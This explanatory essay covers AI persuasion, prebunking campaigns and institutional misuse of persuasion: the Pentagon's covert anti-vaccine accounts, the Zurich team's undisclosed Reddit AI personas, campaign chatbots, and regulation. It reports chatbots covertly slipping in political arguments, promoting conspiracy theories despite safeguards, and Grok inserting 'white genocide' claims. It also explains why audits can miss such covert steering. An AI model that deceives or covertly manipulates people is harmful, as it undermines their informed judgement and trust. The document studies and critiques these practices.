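Prebunks are now easy to make, but each draft still needs reliable facts and a test. The election prebunks drew on CISA's published answers, and Carey and colleagues note that CISA no longer helps states respond to election misinformation. A language model can rewrite official facts for a thousand rumours, but it can't inspect a voting machine to establish those facts. Some questions, such as whether a neighbourhood should build denser housing, have no official answer. PERIL found that even a sensible script can do harm, and detecting that harm takes time and hundreds of participants, however quickly a model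 wrote the script.

A prebunk must also reach people before the persuasion does. In *Prebunking at Scale* (2025), the fact-checking organisations Full Fact and Maldita.es admit that fact-checkers rarely publish prebunks in the short period before a false story takes off. Their project uses AI to transcribe short videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, group similar claims together and alert fact-checkers when a harmful story starts to grow. People then check the results. More than 40 European organisations are involved, and the first version covered five languages. This could save days when a rumour spreads in public, but it wouldn't detect an argument that a chatbot makes in thousands of private conversations, because there is no public video to transcribe.

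Even a timely warning may not reach many people. The advertising campaigns on X missed most of the users on their lists. PERIL's videos got 78,700 views through popular creators on TikTok and Instagram, a decent start but very small compared with the audience for a national election. Chun and colleagues say that most people will rarely encounter an inoculation message outside an experiment.

Finally, people have to believe the message. The ElectionBot prebunks did fairly well here, lowering belief in the rumour by about 0.3 points among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But Republicans started at about 7 out of 10, so on average they still mostly agreed with the rumour afterwards. The choice of messenger may help. Among Republicans in the 2022 experiment, statements by other Republicans raised acceptance of Biden's victory by 11 points, compared with 6 for the prebunk with CISA's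 facts.

The prebunks were also tested against fairly weak misinformation. In the two ElectionBot experiments, the misleading articles raised unprepared readers' belief by 0.43 and 0.19 points out of 10, or about 4 and 2 points on a 100-point scale. The GPT-4o chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories raised belief by 12 to 14 points on the 100-point scale.

### How much would a campaign achieve?

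A rough calculation shows why reach matters so much. Suppose a warning halves a chatbot's influence on anyone who has it in mind, using Orchinik and Rand's estimate of 48%, which may be too high. A campaign shows the warning to 30% of users, and half of those remember it when they next talk to a persuasive chatbot. The share of total influence it removes is:

0.48 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.072, or about 7%

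| How people get the warning | Reduction if remembered | See it | Remember it | Total influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign in advance | 48% | 30% | 50% | 7% |
| Campaign with twice the reach | 48% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| Campaign in advance, weaker warning | 24% | 30% | 50% | 4% |
| In every relevant conversation | 48% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| In every relevant conversation, weaker warning | 24% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

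All these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the 30% or the 50% for a warning about chatbots. The calculation also assumes that the people who see the warning are as easy to persuade as everyone else. They may well be more careful, in which case the campaign would achieve less. The last two rows optimistically assume that people keep paying attention to a warning they see every time.

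Still, showing the weaker warning in every conversation removes more than three times as much influence as using the stronger one in the basic campaign. Using AI to write a hundred versions of the campaign's message wouldn't change the result much unless the extra versions reached more people or were easier to remember.

### When the operator is the persuader

The company or campaign that runs a chatbot is in the best position to show a warning in every conversation, but if it is using the chatbot to persuade people, it may leave the warning out even where the law requires one.

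A browser, phone or app store could show the notice instead, since it is already in use when the conversation starts. It wouldn't have access to the chatbot's hidden instructions, though, and a warning about every chatbot would also weaken the influence of honest ones. Outside auditors could run the regular checks that Velez and colleagues suggest and publish a list of chatbots that push one side, so that the browser warns people only about those. None of the trials described here tested such a system, and some companies that make browsers and phones also sell chatbots.

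Other channels don't depend on the chatbot's operator, but most of them reach people before or after the conversation. Caltech says the ElectionBot team is working with state officials on chatbots that answer voters' questions from their own state's laws and procedures. These would help people who already suspect something is wrong and go to check. For the 2024 European elections, a network of fact-checkers and researchers issued daily fact-checks and early warnings, according to the European Commission's *Working with independent fact-checking organisations*. Moldova held several elections in 2024 and 2025, and local news outlets there tried to fill their communities with factual reporting before Russian-backed disinformation arrived, according to IMS (2025), an organisation that supports independent media. People may trust a local paper they already read more than a new campaign, and the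 paper can repeat the message every week.

These groups need money, and staying independent of one persuader can leave them dependent on another company. According to Faktograf's *Prebunking at scale*, Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the European fact-checkers' project. Google also owns YouTube, one of the platforms the project monitors, and makes the chatbot Gemini. The fact-checkers would be in an awkward position if they needed to warn people about Gemini, though the funding doesn't mean that Google influences what they publish.

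## Can institutions refrain from using AI persuasion for their own causes?

A health ministry that runs a chatbot to answer vaccine rumours could make it argue for the government's housing policy with just one new paragraph of instructions. Chatbots cost little, and in experiments they have changed more minds than champion debaters did. The ministry may think its policy is right, and may expect its opponents to use chatbots first. Governments were tempted to use persuasion for their own causes long before AI, as the Committee on Public Information shows, and the most serious recent case didn't involve chatbots either.

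### The Pentagon and a Chinese vaccine

In the spring of 2020, American military staff and contractors in Tampa, Florida, began using fake social media accounts to turn people abroad against Chinese medical aid. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic*, published in June 2024, identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos. They posted that Chinese masks and test kits were fake and that the coming vaccine might be rat poison. Posts aimed at Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East stressed a claim that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which its maker, Sinovac, denied.

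The officers believed they were responding to an attack. Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American serviceman brought the virus to Wuhan. China was also offering vaccines to poorer countries while the United States put its own citizens first. "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's," one senior officer told Reuters. Another said they hadn't been looking at it from a public health perspective.

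At least six senior State Department officials objected to the military's anti-vaccine propaganda, but a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass diplomats. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily spotted the military's accounts. The military promised to stop spreading Covid propaganda but continued. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but Reuters found deceptive Covid posts from that summer.

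Nobody knows how much harm the campaign did. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated, but many had distrusted vaccines since a dengue vaccine scare several years earlier, and many distrusted China. Reuters couldn't establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024) says the Philippine health department asked for an investigation after the report appeared.

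The campaign closely resembled prebunking in form. Its makers began warning Filipinos about an untrustworthy source months before the Chinese vaccine arrived, and they thought they were countering foreign propaganda. It differed from a legitimate warning because they hid who they were and didn't care whether the warning was accurate.

In a later review, the Pentagon faulted the contractor for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the target country, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations. In February 2024 the same contractor won a $493 million contract to continue providing secret influence services.

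### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Language models could make such accounts much harder to spot. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the team's own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), no user ever said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

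For each chosen post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. The account posted the winning reply after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. For some posts, the researchers also used a model to guess the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of the user's earlier posts and comments.

| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
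|---|---|
| Human users | 2.7% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9.0% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that saw the post and the user's profile | 18.0% |

These figures probably exaggerate the AI's advantage. The human average includes careless comments, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers also discarded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. Users award deltas publicly, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later. The profiling, perhaps the most intrusive part of the experiment, added only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

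In April 2025, the moderators of a Reddit forum told users that researchers had posted AI-written comments there, some from accounts claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that the forum's users ask for opposing arguments, that a researcher had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it.

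Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users could no longer trust that they were arguing with people, and the forum depends on that trust. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. The researchers were right that this method is less realistic, since it can't show how a user would respond in a live exchange. But they never asked the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

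The team later apologised. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* also reports a dispute about who was responsible. The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university replied that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised following Reddit's rules. It added that the lead researcher had left before the study began. But the moderators say a university ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and judged the risks minimal. Reddit made legal demands, and according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the results were not to be published.

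The team ends its summary by warning that AI accounts could join online communities unnoticed. Its members had run such accounts themselves because they were confident that the warning was valuable.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs in the open

A chatbot can persuade people without using fake personas. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled chatbot claims true and one misleading.

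Participants had agreed to take part, knew they were talking to an AI, and could look up what it told them. When someone named a conspiracy that really happened, the conversation didn't reduce belief in it. The team also put a version online that anyone can use, knowing what it is for. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such dialogues, so the result doesn't rest on one study.

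Openness limits who benefits, though, because someone certain that a government controls the chatbot can refuse to talk to it. An institution may then be tempted to send the same arguments through an account that looks like a neighbour's.

### Candidates' chatbots in the 2026 midterms

A few days before the November election, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, was using AI chatbots to text voters. Parsi described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local support. He called using the chatbots probably the most complicated decision of the campaign, and said they were another way to make people feel listened to.

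A person usually writes a campaign's first text, and an AI takes over when the voter answers, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). The chatbots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. Convos, a supplier, helped about 10 campaigns in 2025 and had signed up roughly 50 by July 2026. Deseret News (2026) reports that its models learn entirely from the candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. Card stacking is therefore built in, because a voter who asks about the other candidate gets a one-sided answer.

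Both parties buy AI campaign tools. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) describes a Republican firm that automatically generates hundreds of versions of an ad, and progressive start-ups that sell similar tools. NPR's sources thought Republicans were adopting AI faster. One Republican strategist explained that his side was "focused on winning with the tools that we have".

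Campaigns still have difficulty getting voters to talk. Vector Political, another supplier, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. If each conversation raised the chance that the person would vote for the candidate by 10 percentage points, which is probably generous in a partisan race, the campaign would gain about one vote per 1,000 texts, which could decide a very close contest but few others.

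Suppliers told NPR that their clients didn't want publicity, partly because nobody knew how voters would react. Josh Justice, whose conventional texting company competes with these suppliers, thinks campaigns should tell voters immediately that they're talking to a chatbot. North Dakota and California already require this disclosure in the first message, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule.

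In the British trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label did almost nothing to reduce a chatbot's persuasive effect, while revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved it. A text message that clearly names a candidate's campaign already reveals much of the aim. But a voter in Cleveland told NPR that she can't tell who sends her political texts, so naming the sender may matter more than labeling the message as AI.

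### Should an honest institution hold back?

False beliefs about vaccines can kill people, and a conversation with an accurate chatbot may correct those beliefs. A health agency that refuses to use one leaves the subject to groups with fewer scruples. This is a good reason for the agency to persuade people openly. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a rival uses fake accounts, the agency is justified in replying honestly, but it should use fake accounts itself only if honesty would fail and the deception would do more good than harm.

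Being honest about the aim reduces the effect, by 6.3 points in the British trial. An official who thinks lives are at stake may find it hard to give up half the benefit. But hiding the aim can also weaken the effect, because secret persuaders have to be subtle. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, the stealth assistant had about a tenth of the effect of one open argument.

An agency that hides its aim also risks exposure. Suppose hiding it adds 6.3 points to a campaign's effect, but exposure would halve the effect of the agency's next ten open campaigns. It would then lose about 3.15 points in each, or 31.5 in total, so the expected loss exceeds the gain once the chance of exposure passes 20%. Only the 6.3-point figure comes from the trial; the other assumptions are invented. The calculation also leaves out the view that deceiving citizens is wrong whether or not it benefits the agency.

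An agency that considers only its own reputation will underestimate the damage, which can spread to institutions that did nothing wrong. According to Reuters, the Central Intelligence Agency used a fake hepatitis vaccination program in Pakistan while hunting for Osama bin Laden. When the program was exposed, it led to a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign, including attacks on health workers.

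Institutions can also be wrong in good faith. A health department in 1961 would gladly have used a chatbot to promote yearly chest X-rays for everyone, one of the beliefs that McGuire's students learned to defend. The chatbot's success in persuading people wouldn't have shown that the advice was wrong. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories, 91% of which a fact-checking model rated false. Yet in the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They judged the two chatbots about equally unbiased, and trust in AI rose more among participants the chatbot had misled. An institution therefore couldn't rely on user satisfaction to detect its own mistakes.

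An institution could instead commit to using only accurate arguments. When the researchers gave GPT-4o that instruction, the share of plainly false claims in its case for a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model lost most of its power to promote the theories but debunked them almost as well as before. An institution whose cause is sound should therefore lose little by accepting the same rule. The rule helps much less on questions such as denser housing, where a chatbot can pick accurate facts to support either side.

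### Teaching people or steering them

An institution that gives up persuasion may still want to teach people to resist it. *Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes policies that steer people's behaviour (nudges) from policies that build their competence (boosts). Enrolling workers in a pension by default nudges them towards saving. Teaching them how interest compounds is a boost, because they can use the skill for their own ends, including to decide against the pension. Lateral reading is also a boost, since pupils can use it to check their teacher's sources.

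Prebunking can be either. An issue-based prebunk is meant to leave people with a particular belief, such as that officials count mail ballots securely. This can be fully justified when the belief is true, but it mainly gives people a conclusion. A lesson on manipulation techniques is closer to a boost, but Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff expect a real boost to outlast the intervention, and the effects of many short lessons fade within weeks.

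The examples a program chooses matter as much as the technique it teaches. Suppose a government makes a video about fearmongering and takes every example from its opponents' speeches. Even if each example is fair and viewers learn what fearmongering is, they will also learn to distrust those opponents. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis faced this complaint because its targets were mostly right-wing. The climate inoculation tested in 12 countries was also one-sided, though it didn't deceive anyone.

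A chatbot company choosing the wording of its own AI-literacy lesson would also have reason to prefer a reassuring notice, like the one that had no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, over Orchinik and Rand's warning about manipulation.

Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, urge governments and platforms to give people "preventive corrective information". They draw on a review of 24 trials with more than 33,000 participants, in which such information reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Most of their recommendations are forms of boosting, including explanations of how AI systems generate text and reminders to think about accuracy. But somebody has to decide what is correct before information can be called "corrective". Participants may also have found the misinformation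 less credible merely because they had become more suspicious, and a government might welcome such suspicion if it were directed at its critics.

Fictional examples, such as those from *Star Wars* in one inoculation video, avoid some of the bias that can arise when a sponsor chooses the examples. Evaluations would be more informative if they included the sponsor's own messages among the items viewers rate afterwards. If viewers of a government's video on fearmongering recognise the tactic only in the opposition's advertisements, the video has steered them rather than given them a skill they can use against the government too. A sponsor could also let people from several parties choose the examples, though this would not help groups that no party represents.

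### Rules that could hold institutions back

Good intentions didn't restrain the Pentagon or the Zurich researchers, so outside rules matter. The main ones cover different institutions and leave large gaps:

| Rule | Who is bound | Who checks | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | National regulators | Military and national security uses; systems built only for research |
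| US limits on domestic propaganda | Federal agencies, including the military | Congress and its auditors | Audiences abroad; most openly attributed messages |
| State chatbot disclosure laws | Campaigns texting voters in North Dakota and California | State authorities | Any persuasion that carries the disclosure |
| AI companies' usage policies | Their customers | The company | The company's own conduct; models that people run themselves |
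| Research ethics review | Mainly university researchers | Ethics committees | Most tests by companies and campaigns |
| EU platform audits | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Auditors paid by the platform, and the European Commission | Smaller services |

The European ban, which has applied since February 2025, is narrower than it sounds. It covers subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that used deception to shift voters' views on housing by a few points might well fall outside the ban, because significant harm would be hard to show. One that used accurate but selective facts would be even less likely to be covered. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each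 country decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. This would cover a chatbot that talks to voters but not software that only organises a campaign's logistics. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

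American rules against propaganda protect Americans, but they did not protect the Filipinos targeted by the military's vaccine campaign. Reuters notes that the military may not aim propaganda at Americans and found no evidence that the campaign did. Within the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, mainly objects when an agency hides its role. In 2015, it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the ban on agency propaganda by getting supporters to post a message about a clean-water rule without telling readers that the agency had written it. The agency disagreed. An agency chatbot that openly argued for the same rule would be much harder to challenge.

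AI companies can act faster than legislators, and they control the models. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning. Anthropic loosened a similar ban in September 2025 and now prohibits political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, allowed general political persuasion but forbade political arguments tailored to exploit a particular person or group. That ban targets the weaker danger, since personal information seems to add much less to a chatbot's persuasiveness than a large supply of facts does.

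The models don't reliably enforce such policies. When Costello's team told the ordinary GPT-4o to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to in 97% of conversations, the same rate as a version without safeguards. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them not to manipulate people and treats influence they wouldn't want to disclose as a warning sign. Yet Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models behind Velez and colleagues' stealth assistant, followed instructions to slip undisclosed political arguments into conversations. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories suggest that companies can train models to resist such instructions.

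A usage policy also doesn't restrain the company that wrote it. Velez's team chose basic income partly because AI developers have an interest in the idea. Sam Altman, for example, chairs a non-profit that studies it. In a side experiment, the team paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations compared with people whose assistant gave a balanced view, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A company that owned both a social network and a chatbot could do this to customers who asked the chatbot for information.

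Ethics committees work best when researchers accept their advice. According to 404 Media, the Zurich committee's decisions weren't legally binding. An ethics expert interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) would allow research without consent only if no other method could answer the question and the knowledge was worth it. The researchers would also have to tell participants as soon as possible, let them withdraw their data, and get the agreement of whoever runs the community. Velez's team also hid its instructions, but from volunteers who knew they were in a study, and the review boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt. The University of Zurich now plans to consult online communities before experimenting on them, but such a rule wouldn't cover a campaign running the same test on voters.

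That leaves outside audits, which don't depend on the persuader's cooperation. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed immediately. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and began publishing the instructions. This helps, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the published instructions are complete, and training can bias a model without any instruction.

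Regularly asking a chatbot the same questions would catch a clumsy change like Grok's, and probably a steady tilt towards one party. It could miss an assistant like Velez's, which argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, because its opposing arguments would roughly cancel out in the average answer. To catch this, an auditor would need hundreds of test accounts with different stated opinions and weeks of ordinary conversation history, and would have to keep the company from recognising them as tests.
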